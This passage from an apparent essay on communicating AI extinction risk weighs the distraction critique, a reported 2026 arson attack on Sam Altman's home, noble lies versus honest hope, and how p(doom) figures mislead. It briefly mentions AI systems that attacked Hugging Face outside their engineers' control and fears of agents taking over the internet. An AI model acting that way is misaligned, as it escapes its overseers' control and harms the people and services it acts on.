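Some journalists make a more political version of the argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk "highly convenient" whether or not the three men believe them, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the press for letting the industry set the terms of the debate. When Hinton backed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks journalists too readily assume that a technology's makers know best what it will do. In a shorter piece, *Beyond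 the robot apocalypse* (2024), Jecker's group explains that they would rather start with the power of the companies.

Price answers that people can care about both kinds of harm, and that regulators need to deal with both. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, whose editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In his view, they had forgotten a basic principle of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude guide, he notes that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that nobody should accept a higher risk from a technology that threatens the species. Hubinger's minimum of 10% is a million times that rate.

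Price shows that the risk deserves serious attention, but not how much of the news it should fill. Space in the news is limited, even if readers can care about both extinction and other concerns. But Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found in three experiments that talk of extinction did not displace other concerns. The two kinds of concern may even reinforce each other, since Lichtenberg gives anger over data centres as one reason Coxon's thread spread so far.

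The argument from distraction also depends on how likely extinction is. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and it would be odd to call that a distraction from biased software. If the chance is one in a million, expected deaths fall to 8,000, and the critics have a much better case. The lion in the story could calm the other animals because the hare was wrong. Critics who think the forecasts are equally wrong should argue that directly, as Ball tries to do. Jecker's group doesn't go that far, and concludes that people should take extinction seriously alongside other concerns.

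Part of their case has also become less relevant. They argued largely against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, objecting that it neglects people alive today. Someone who fears a catastrophe by 2036 is worried about people alive today, including those in Mozambique.

Any speaker could take attention from other problems, but Lennard's charge applies most strongly to the heads of AI companies. They are responsible for some of the present harms and gain when the conversation moves elsewhere. A university scientist can largely avoid the charge by talking about both present harms and the forecasts.

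### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, according to federal prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

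*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), describes a document that police found on the defendant. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of people who ran or invested in AI companies. The second part was about "our impending extinction". If the defendant wrote the document, fear of extinction is a documented motive.

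The case had not reached a verdict when he appeared in court in July. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the local US attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to change public policy.

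A speaker can contribute to this kind of violence without mentioning it. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that attacking its chief executive is self-defence. Large audiences make this more likely. If only one listener in ten million reasoned that way, an audience of 100 million would include ten such people.

That rate is invented, but it helps show what the main harm would be. If each of the ten killed one person with forty years left to live, the loss would be 400 years of life, far less than the 27,400 years lost to worry in the earlier example of an insider's warning. The political damage could be greater. After an attack, opponents can portray everyone who fears AI as dangerous, and legislators may stop listening to the peaceful majority.

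A single attack is weak evidence about how often this happens. Villalobos did not trace the man's beliefs to any particular forecast, and the man might have become violent over something else if his lawyer is right about the psychosis. And if the risk of violence were enough to require silence, nobody could warn the public that a factory was poisoning a river, because someone might attack the factory's owner.

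Speakers can reduce the risk without going silent. The reasoning that leads from the forecast to the attack is bad even on its own terms, because killing one executive would leave the company, its rivals and their research in place. People who warn large audiences can say this, condemn violence, and direct listeners to laws and elections. All of them have reason to do so, since a listener may act violently whether or not the speaker was sincere. The reason is strongest for speakers who call named executives murderers or tell their audience that lawful methods have already failed.

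## The case for leading with hope, and whether it is honest

A speaker who worries that bleak forecasts cause despair, but doesn't want to keep quiet, can describe the danger while emphasizing what could go right or what people could do about it. Amodei does both in his essays. Only the second kind of hope gives listeners something to do, since they can work for a law that limits what AI companies build but can only look forward to a cure for a disease.

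Nat Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the wording of public messages affects people's thinking. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), he reports that the public thinks of AI either as progress towards utopia or as an unavoidable apocalypse. He objects to both views because they make the future look settled, and people who think it is settled see no point in regulation. He would rather remind people that human beings make AI products and that lawmakers can control the companies, as they do in other industries.

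Some hopeful speakers may not believe what they are saying. A researcher who privately expects disaster but talks in public about cures may be deceiving people for their own good, a practice philosophers have argued about since Plato.

### Noble lies

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a founding myth for his ideal city. Citizens would be told that they grew inside the earth, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The myth is false, but citizens who believed it would care for the city and accept their place in it. In the translation quoted in *The Noble Lie* (2007), a chapter on the passage, Socrates wants a lie "which will be believed by everybody - including the rulers, ideally". A 2025 teaching edition, also called *The Noble Lie*, explains that only rulers may tell such a lie, because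 they are philosophers who love the truth and so know how to use a falsehood well.

A "noble lie" now means any falsehood told for the good of the listeners or the public. A researcher would be telling one if she thought the chance of extinction was 80% but told a television audience it was 5%, hoping that calmer people would support better laws.

The case for lying to give people hope is that the lie does more good than the truth. In an example published by Santa Clara University, a dying woman asks her son to put her money in her coffin. He promises to but doesn't mean it, because the money would be useless there and could help the poor. If only the results matter, he is right to lie. The condition for a duty to warn, taken alone, also fails to rule out such a lie.

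The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1999, first published in 1978) has separate chapters on lies for the public good, paternalistic lies, and lies to the sick and dying. Fullinwider sets out her argument in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Bok asks readers to imagine a world where nobody could rely on what others told them. People would have to check everything themselves, and they couldn't even get an education, because pupils have to take most of what they read on trust. Everyone therefore gains when people generally tell the truth. A liar wants others to keep telling the truth but makes an exception for herself, with no good reason to think she is special.

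Bok starts from a strong presumption against lying, which a good enough reason can overcome. But she doesn't trust liars to judge their own reasons, because people tempted to lie easily find a good cause, and the people they deceive almost never agree that it was good enough. She therefore asks anyone considering a lie to look first for a truthful alternative. If there is none, they should ask whether a reasonable public would accept their reasons, and try those reasons out on people unlike themselves.

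Some comforting lies might be acceptable. Most passengers on a burning ferry would forgive a steward who told them there was plenty of time, if that stopped a crush at the lifeboats. His lie lasts a few minutes and serves a plan they would have agreed to. The researcher would have to keep up her 5% figure for years, while voters used it to decide whether to demand a shutdown. Couples might also use it to decide whether to have children, and few of these people would be grateful when they found out she had misled them.

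They probably would find out. Researchers regularly discuss their estimates with colleagues, any of whom can go public, as Coxon did. In a lecture published by MassINC, a Massachusetts think tank, Bok suggested studying deceit the way public health researchers study tobacco or poor sanitation, as something whose harm adds up across a society. This approach suits AI forecasts because listeners who can't check a forecast must rely on their trust in the forecaster, and one exposed lie would reduce trust in honest forecasters too.

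Plato hoped that even the rulers would believe the noble lie. That would be especially dangerous at a frontier AI lab, where an executive who keeps repeating a falsely reassuring risk estimate may start to base plans on it.

But outright lies are probably the smaller part of the problem. Fullinwider describes a doctor who has seen a patient's preliminary test results, which are bad. The doctor walks into the hospital room looking cheerful and tells the patient, truthfully, that the final results will arrive tomorrow. He hasn't lied, but he has deceived the patient, and a hopeful speaker on AI can deceive an audience the same way without saying anything false.

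### How a pessimist can hope

Suppose the researcher decides to tell the truth. Even if she puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, she can say something hopeful, because hope is not the same as optimism.

On the standard philosophical account of hope, a person hopes for an outcome when she wants it and thinks it possible but not certain. An optimist wants it and thinks it more likely than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) notes that nearly all versions of the standard account set no minimum probability, so people can hope for a miraculous cure that they don't expect. A researcher who wants humanity to survive and gives it a 20% chance isn't an optimist, and she would mislead people if she posed as one, but she can hope for survival without changing her estimate.

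The standard account seems incomplete, because two people can want survival equally and both put its probability at 20%, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Philosophers have proposed several additions. Luc Bovens (1999), in *The value of hope*, adds mental imaging, meaning that a hopeful person spends some time picturing the outcome. Huber (2024), in *Imaginative Hope*, retells Bovens's example of Sophie, who arrives late at a party and asks the host whether he had hoped she would come. The host believed she might come and would have been glad to see her, but Bovens says he hadn't hoped for it if he never gave it any thought.

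Bovens also thinks that hope can be worth having even when it doesn't affect the outcome. Picturing a good outcome is pleasant and teaches people what they care about, and thinking about how someone else might flourish is part of loving them. That gives a parent a reason to hope even if they have no influence over AI. Critics reply that a despairing person can picture the good outcome just as vividly, so picturing it can't be all that separates hope from despair.

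Adrienne Martin's proposal fits the researcher better. On her account, a hopeful person also treats the probability as good enough to permit hopeful activities, such as making plans and working for the outcome, and treats her desire for the outcome as a reason to do them. Two researchers can both put the chance of survival at 20%, and one may despair and take that as a reason to stop while the other hopes and takes it as a reason to campaign for a treaty. For Martin, whether the probability is good enough depends on the activity, so a 20% chance of survival can permit someone to work for survival without permitting a company to keep racing.

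In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Philip Pettit (2004) argues instead that strong hope consists in acting as if the outcome were going to happen, or had a good chance of happening, much as a cautious person acts as if a feared event were coming. Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves this way, and that they see the odds as they are and consider them good enough to justify trying. The disagreement matters for public speakers because someone who acts as if the odds were good can easily start talking as if they were. On Martin's account, a speaker can be hopeful and still state the odds accurately.

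Hope may still require some minimum chance of success. A few philosophers, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, hold that it is rational only if the outcome is probable enough. Few people would call hope irrational at a 20% chance of survival. For people who think the chance is below any such minimum, Eliezer Yudkowsky offered "death with dignity" instead of hope.

### Three things a hopeful speaker might say

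Suppose the researcher also thinks that an international treaty limiting AI development would cut the risk from 80% to 60%. She could speak hopefully to an audience in at least three ways:

- "The risk is about 5%." This is a false probability, and so a lie.
- "AI could cure cancer, and thousands of talented people are working to make it safe." Both claims may be true, but most listeners will come away thinking that she expects things to go well.
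- "I think we will probably lose, but a treaty would double our chance of surviving." This tells them what she believes and what action could achieve.

Her grounds for hope in the last statement come from the difference between two probabilities:

**P(catastrophe if people don't act) − P(catastrophe if they do)**

The difference for her treaty is 20 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks nothing anyone does will change it has a much lower p(doom), but the difference is zero. That person has less to offer an audience that wants to help, so a pessimist can sometimes honestly give a more hopeful speech than an optimist.

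Even true statements about the benefits of action can mislead. "A treaty would double our chance of surviving" sounds much better than "with a treaty, we would still probably die", although both describe a fall in the risk of death from 80% to 60%. The researcher can lead with the first, but she should give the starting figure, or at least say that she thinks the odds are bad, so that the audience knows what is being doubled. She also shouldn't let anyone think that a letter to a legislator will cut the risk by the full 20 points, since one letter makes the treaty only very slightly more likely.

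### The disclosure test

Selective emphasis is the hard case, since nobody can say everything and every speaker has to choose. Bok's appeal to a reasonable public suggests a simple test for it. **Would the speaker mind if the listeners learned her full view and why she chose this emphasis?**

If the researcher said afterwards, "I think we will probably lose, and I talked about the treaty because that's where you can help", her audience might be shaken but would have no complaint about the speech. If she had talked only about cancer cures and then explained, "I think we will probably die, and I didn't want to upset you", many of them would feel that she had managed their feelings. That second speech would work only if she kept her reason for it secret.

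A speaker might object to disclosing her full forecast for innocent reasons, such as the risk that a journalist would quote the number without the reasoning. The test is therefore whether she objects because her listeners would feel misled. A child can't take in the full view yet, so a parent can ask, "Would I mind if my daughter learned at eighteen what I believed, and why I put it this way?"

Speakers can pass the test and still be wrong, because it measures candour. Someone who has talked himself into a comfortable belief will pass easily, and so will someone too shameless to mind. Bok therefore requires people to consult others as well as their own conscience. Three hopeful texts show what the test detects and what it misses.

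### "Solvable, not hopeless"

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes advice for people who want to discuss AI safety with friends. *How to Talk About AI Safety* tells them to mention that engineers, researchers and policymakers are working on safeguards, because reassurance together with concrete action "makes the topic feel solvable, not hopeless". A longer version, *How to discuss AI Risks*, warns that a speaker who offers no hope will leave people feeling hopeless.

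Most of the advice is clearly honest. Both versions say openly that AI could threaten human survival. The longer one tells speakers to admit their uncertainty and the disagreement among experts, and to explain that ordinary people can write to their representatives and vote on the issue. A listener who later read the guide would find few surprises in it. One might be that a friend who asked about their job worries was also looking for what the guide calls a "natural entry point" to talk about AI risk.

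The weak spot in this advice is the word "feel". A speaker who thinks the problem is solvable can say so, but one who doesn't could follow the same advice to produce a feeling she thinks is mistaken, and she would fail the test.

The suggested grounds for hope also describe effort but not results. The longer guide mentions that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to government evaluations, and thirty countries are coordinating through similar institutes. (The US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025.) Someone who hears this list may assume that the safeguards will be ready in time, even though Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic lacks a plan. Adding a sentence such as "nobody has solved it yet, and more testing would help" would fix this.

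### "You will be OK"

Boaz Barak's *You will be OK* is harder to judge. Barak is a computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI. He posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum with many writers who worry about AI. He wrote it after another post there, about turning 20 in a "probable pre-apocalypse", made him concerned for the forum's young readers.

Barak's main argument doesn't depend on good odds. He says that people who face a probability X of doom they can't control should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, where their choices matter. He points to the Americans and Russians who went about their lives for decades despite a real chance of nuclear war. Where people have some control, as with car accidents, he says they should take sensible precautions and then stop thinking about the risk. He adds that governments and companies, including his own, should still prepare for the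 worst.

Readers objected to the title. One wrote that nobody could honestly and confidently say "You will be OK", and another suggested "act like you will be OK". On 1 January 2026 Barak added an explanation. He meant the title as a prediction that AI will most likely improve life enormously for the great majority of people, and as a "working hypothesis" that people should live day to day as if they will be OK, whatever the odds. He didn't mean that every reader would be OK or that a catastrophe was ruled out. He admitted that a longer title would have been more accurate, but kept the short one.

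The post is honest when read with its addendum. Barak named his employer's interest, explained why he chose the emphasis and told readers that they should disagree with his predictions. But the title is misleading on its own, because a reader who saw only those four words would take them as a promise, and authors can't expect everyone to reach an addendum.

His two meanings also need separate support. The working hypothesis is close to Pettit's account of hope, and someone who puts the probability of doom at 80% could still adopt much of it. The prediction is optimism in the strict sense. Barak declined to give a probability of doom, and "most likely" leaves room for a lot of risk. One commenter pointed out that most people avoid smoking and wear seatbelts to guard against outcomes that are unlikely. Barak replied, fairly, that he had recommended precautions wherever people have some control.

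The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who works at MIRI and was thinking more about jobs and money than extinction. The commenter argued that young people can't tell which expert to believe, so they can't tell what to prepare for, and that hearing the future is uncertain doesn't comfort them because the uncertainty is what frightens them. The commenter would have thanked a trusted older friend for the same words, but objected to hearing them from Barak because he was earning his living from the technology. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people fear, and maybe not the most important part.

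Another commenter suspected that AI labs select strongly for optimists. If so, Barak could be completely candid and still too hopeful, and the disclosure test wouldn't detect it. Readers would have to compare his views with those of people who have no stake in a lab.

### "What We Tell Our Kids About AI"

Two weeks after Coxon's thread, Karnal and Kreiter warned in TIME (*What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, 2026) that people may become so consumed by what might go wrong with AI that they "stop paying attention to what is beginning to go right". This is selective emphasis, but Karnal and Kreiter say so and give their reason, which is half of what the test requires.

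Their honesty also depends on what they think of the danger. If they believe it is small, they have nothing to hide, but if they privately agreed with Hubinger's 10%, parents who took comfort from the essay would have a right to feel misled. Their argument is also about attention, and a parent can accept all of it without changing their estimate of the risk, because good news such as a new medicine doesn't make superintelligence any easier to control.

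Hopeful forecasts need as much checking as grim ones. In *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, Huffington (2026) called predictions that AI will cure all diseases overblown and oversimplified. A parent who promises a child that AI will cure every disease may be as wrong as one who insists it will kill everyone, and the child will find both claims equally hard to check.

### Whether comfort weakens the response

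Pessimists object that even perfectly candid hope makes people comfortable, and comfortable people don't act. Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, compares AI to Pandora's box and urges people to heed the warnings of AI's developers before it fully escapes. In Hesiod's version of the myth, only hope remained inside after all the evils had flown out. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant this as good news. Hope might be a comfort that stirs people to act, or the idle kind that a lazy man enjoys when he should be working.

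Pessimists fear the kind of hope that leads to inaction, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk. A voter who puts the risk at 20% would expect the treaty to cut it by 10 percentage points. If a reassuring speech persuades her that the risk is only 2%, she would expect a cut of 1 point, and would have a tenth of the reason to accept higher prices or slower medical progress in exchange. Schopenhauer thought that hope distorts judgement in this way, by making what people want look probable.

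But this objection applies only to hope that lowers the listener's estimate of the danger. If a speaker tells her that the risk is 20% and that a treaty would halve it, she has a reason to support the treaty and no reason to think the current risk is below 20%. Despair can also lower her support, and Kendall-Taylor criticizes two Democratic senators who want to regulate AI for encouraging it. Ruben Gallego said that Congress could not match AI's speed, and Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier facing a rushing stream. Kendall-Taylor thinks such language defeats regulation before the debate has begun. Since 2022, his institute has studied how Americans think about AI, and he reports that messages about human control shift opinion across party lines, though he gives no figures. Other researchers have tested efficacy messages like these on other threats.

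But his own advice can go too far. He tells speakers to stress that AI systems are products "over which humans have control", and he dislikes calling the systems that attacked Hugging Face "agents" with motives. Lawmakers can control companies by passing laws, but OpenAI's engineers didn't have control over those systems at the time, which is why the attack frightened people. A speaker who says "humans have control" without making this distinction is reassuring the audience with a claim that is in doubt.

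Barak's example of the Cold War has a similar problem. Most people did put the bomb out of their minds and go about their lives, but about a million marched in New York in June 1982 to demand an end to the arms race, and others spent their careers negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. If everyone had adopted the working hypothesis all the time, nobody would have marched or negotiated. Barak doesn't ask for that. He wants readers to hold governments and companies to account, but a frightened twenty-year-old who reads only the title could easily miss this.

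## Whether experts should publish a personal probability of catastrophe

A speaker who wants to be honest about the danger still has to decide whether to put a number on it. Boaz Barak declined to give one, while Evan Hubinger posted his on X. Listeners often misunderstand what a researcher means by such a number, even though it seems like the most candid answer the researcher can give.

### What the number means

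A researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is describing how strongly she expects one. She is as confident that AI will cause a catastrophe as she would be of drawing a red ball, without looking, from an urn of 100 balls in which ten are red. Her estimate commits her to a 90% chance of no catastrophe, and to no more than 10% for any specific kind of catastrophe, such as extinction.

An expert can give a personal probability without having counted or calculated anything, and the number doesn't show how much she knows. Someone might give 50% to heads on a fair coin, and also to one of two tennis players she has never heard of. News that one player had injured a knee would immediately change her estimate for the match, but hardly anything would change her estimate for the coin. Estimates of p(doom) are like the one for the match. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that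 when Geoffrey Hinton backed the 10% figure on the BBC, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Three researchers who all say 20%

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the meanings people give the term, including death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after someone builds superintelligence.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each tell a journalist "20%". Anna means that AI will drive humanity extinct within ten years. Ben means some AI catastrophe by 2100, which might leave most people alive but permanently powerless. Clara means a catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, so her overall probability also depends on whether anyone does:

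**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if someone builds it) × P(someone builds it)**

Say Clara thinks there is a 30% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years and a 90% chance by 2100, and ignores the danger from weaker AI. If Anna's and Ben's risks stay the same from year to year, the three answers compare like this:

| Researcher | What "20%" means | Chance within ten years | Chance by 2100 |
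|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Extinction within ten years | 20% | 81% |
| Ben | Any AI catastrophe by 2100 | 3% | 20% |
| Clara | A catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence | 6% | 18% |

Anna's estimate of the risk over the next ten years is almost seven times Ben's. The real gap is wider, because Ben's 3% includes catastrophes that most people survive. The journalist could accurately report that three experts all said 20%, and readers would wrongly conclude that they agreed.

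People can also give very different probabilities of doom while expecting the same outcome. A comment on King's essay gives a hypothetical example in which Alice's p(doom) is 90% and Bob's is 5%. Both think AI will very probably take power from humanity without killing everyone, but only Alice calls that doom. Bob accepts it in exchange for progress. They argue about the odds, but they actually disagree about whether losing power would be so bad.

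One person can honestly give several probabilities, depending on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Public lists tend to show his estimate as 50%. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks well-known people's estimates alongside the risk from ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, with a warning that the estimates use different definitions and often have no time span.

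### From ten years to one

If P is the probability over n years and the risk is the same every year, then:

**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)**

A 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade equals a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because humanity faces each year's risk only if it has survived the previous years, so a 1% annual risk would produce only a 9.6% risk over ten years. At 1.05% a year, the risk over forty years would be 34%.

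Few forecasters think the risk is constant, though. Someone who expects superintelligence in about five years might put the risk at 0.1% a year until then and 2% a year for the five years after, which also adds up to roughly 10% over the decade. After that, the risk could fall almost to zero if people learned to control such systems. A listener can therefore infer little about next year from a ten-year figure, and nothing about 2050.

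### Hinton's two figures

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed and put the chance between "naught percent and 100 percent", then said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*.

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He thought 10% to 20% was plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

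Forecasters call the higher figure Hinton's independent impression, the probability he reaches from his own reasoning. The lower one is his all-things-considered probability, which gives weight to people who disagree with him. It is reasonable to have both, because if several colleagues he respects have seen the same evidence and are less worried, he may have made a mistake that they avoided.

The public has mostly heard the lower figure, 10% to 20%. The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gave it as the chance of extinction within three decades. A few months later, TechSpot gave it as the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans, which is a different event. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, quotes the higher figure and correctly calls it a personal estimate, but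 leaves out the lower one.

Hinton readily explained the adjustment, but someone who hears only "10% to 20%" can't tell that it is a compromise with the views of less worried people.

### How one expert gets counted twice

Compromises like this cause trouble when listeners combine the numbers. Suppose a famous researcher thinks the risk is 50%, and four colleagues, each working alone, arrive at 10%. Their independent impressions average 18%. Then the colleagues, impressed by her reputation, each move halfway towards her, to 30%. If all five publish their all-things-considered probabilities, the average is 34%.

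Although nobody has learned anything new about AI, the famous researcher's opinion now makes up 60% of the average instead of 20%, because it counts in everyone else's answer as well as her own. A journalist could also report that five experts all put the risk at 30% or more, although four of them would have said 10% on their own. A famous optimist could pull the average down in the same way.

If all five defer to one another by moving halfway towards the group's average of 18%, the average doesn't change, but the range shrinks from 10–50% to 14–34%. To an outsider this looks like growing agreement.

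The remedy is to collect independent impressions when combining opinions and to use all-things-considered probabilities when making decisions. A public speaker can give both in two sentences, as Hinton did at METR.

### Reasons to give a number

People who build a dangerous technology should expect the public to ask how dangerous they think it is. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for answering honestly, mainly because "how likely?" leads naturally to "why?". The writer's own estimate is about 80%, though the writer admits to being poorly calibrated on such questions, so the stated odds may not match how often things happen. Only large differences between such estimates matter much. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put the risk above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%, which largely explained why they wanted different laws.

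Words leave more room for misunderstanding than numbers. A "high" risk of extinction might mean 2% to one listener and 60% to another. But cautious numbers can mislead too. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, drawing on private correspondence with researchers, wrote that more than 80% of specialists thought the risk was above 10%, which readers of the public estimate would not have known.

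Publishing a number should also make a forecaster accountable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert predictions were too vague to check. As Harford describes it, Tetlock's standard is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline, and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

Survival wouldn't be strong evidence about which forecast was right either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and a listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives past 2036, the listener should lower the chance that the gloomier forecaster was right only from 50% to 47%.

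Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI forecasters to predict disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can check the predictions about smaller disasters, and Harford thinks these might reveal something about the larger risks. The forecasters put the chance of the worst case, in which AI kills about a tenth of the world's population, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, is sceptical of extrapolating from small harms because AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

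It is easier to hold experts accountable for predictions about the steps towards a catastrophe than for predictions about the catastrophe itself. By September 2027, for example, anyone will be able to check whether AI agents have come close to taking over the internet, as Dario Amodei feared they might.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The two computer scientists write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the prediction seriously without seeing the evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI.

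Forecasters usually rely on past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are called a reference class. Extinction by AI has no good reference class, because forecasters can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

With a good theory, people can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. AI catastrophe depends on politics and future inventions, which don't follow any such rule. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament where experts spent months trying to persuade one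 another, high and low estimates still differed at least a hundredfold.

An excellent record on other questions, such as elections, is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates rare disasters, though forecasters might cite such a record as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. She would give 1% to a one-in-a-million disaster, exaggerating its probability ten-thousandfold. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make at least a hundred million forecasts before their records reliably showed that she was worse. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation lowers the number to about 100,000, which is still far more forecasts than anyone will ever make.

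Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons rather than guesses. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are unreliable, but that doesn't show the risk is low. If nobody can tell whether it is 1% or 30%, that uncertainty gives a government no better grounds for acting as if it were zero. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but it would be just as reasonable to ask for policies that would be adequate even if it is high.

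They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. But there is also pressure to give lower estimates. Lab employees' salaries and shares make it convenient for them to believe their work is safe enough, and the figure Hinton usually gives in public is well below his own estimate.

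Their point about reasons holds up best. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can't justify a law, because nobody is an authority on the odds of extinction. His admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence might help justify one, since he is an authority on what his own team can do.

### False precision and badges

A number can also make a guess sound like a measurement. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. Gold thinks researchers can reasonably warn people and explain how things could go wrong, as long as they leave out the number.

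Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise objects that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. She also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although he wrote "within the next decade", so even a critic examining the forecast closely can misreport it.

Gold's alternative still involves a guess, because listeners who hear "a serious risk" have to supply a number themselves. A range is usually better. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he resigned, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was between 10% and 90%. Even a range that wide is useful, because it showed people that he was neither relaxed nor certain, and they couldn't mistake it for a measurement.

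Some people also use their p(doom) to show which side they are on. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high number has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community, and King worries that this corrupts honest discussion of the odds. Very low numbers can also signal a side. Yann LeCun has called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, which shows his position as clearly as an estimate of 95% would show the opposite one. An estimate given to show allegiance may still be right, but the person who gave it will find it embarrassing to change, so listeners should ask what has made that person change it in the past.

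### Researchers who decline to answer

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes his explanation, which was that he was not particularly confident in his answer and thought that routinely asking people for quick estimates makes the numbers seem more important than they are.

Yudkowsky dislikes being asked for his probability of catastrophe, although he is one of the most pessimistic people in the field. He compares the number's social role to that of a "weird astrological sign". He also objects that people with the same number may expect completely different outcomes, that most people have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities, and that a useful probability would depend on what people do. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

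That question is about what someone thinks should happen, but it is harder to answer. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One commenter thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate.

Refusing to give a probability is honest as long as the listener still learns roughly what the researcher thinks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes it clear that Yudkowsky is worried, so he loses little by withholding a percentage. But a lab scientist who privately fears a 30% chance of extinction, and says only that she doesn't do numbers, leaves the public guessing when it has good reason to ask. She could give a range, or say that the risk is far higher than she would accept when boarding an aeroplane.

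### What a responsible statement would specify

A researcher who does give a number should answer the questions that separated Anna, Ben and Clara, along with the one raised by Hinton's two figures:

- what event she means, and whether most people would survive it
- the year by which she expects it, if it happens
- what she assumes about whether superintelligence gets built and what governments do
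- whether the number is her own impression or includes other people's views
- how wide her range is, and what it rests on

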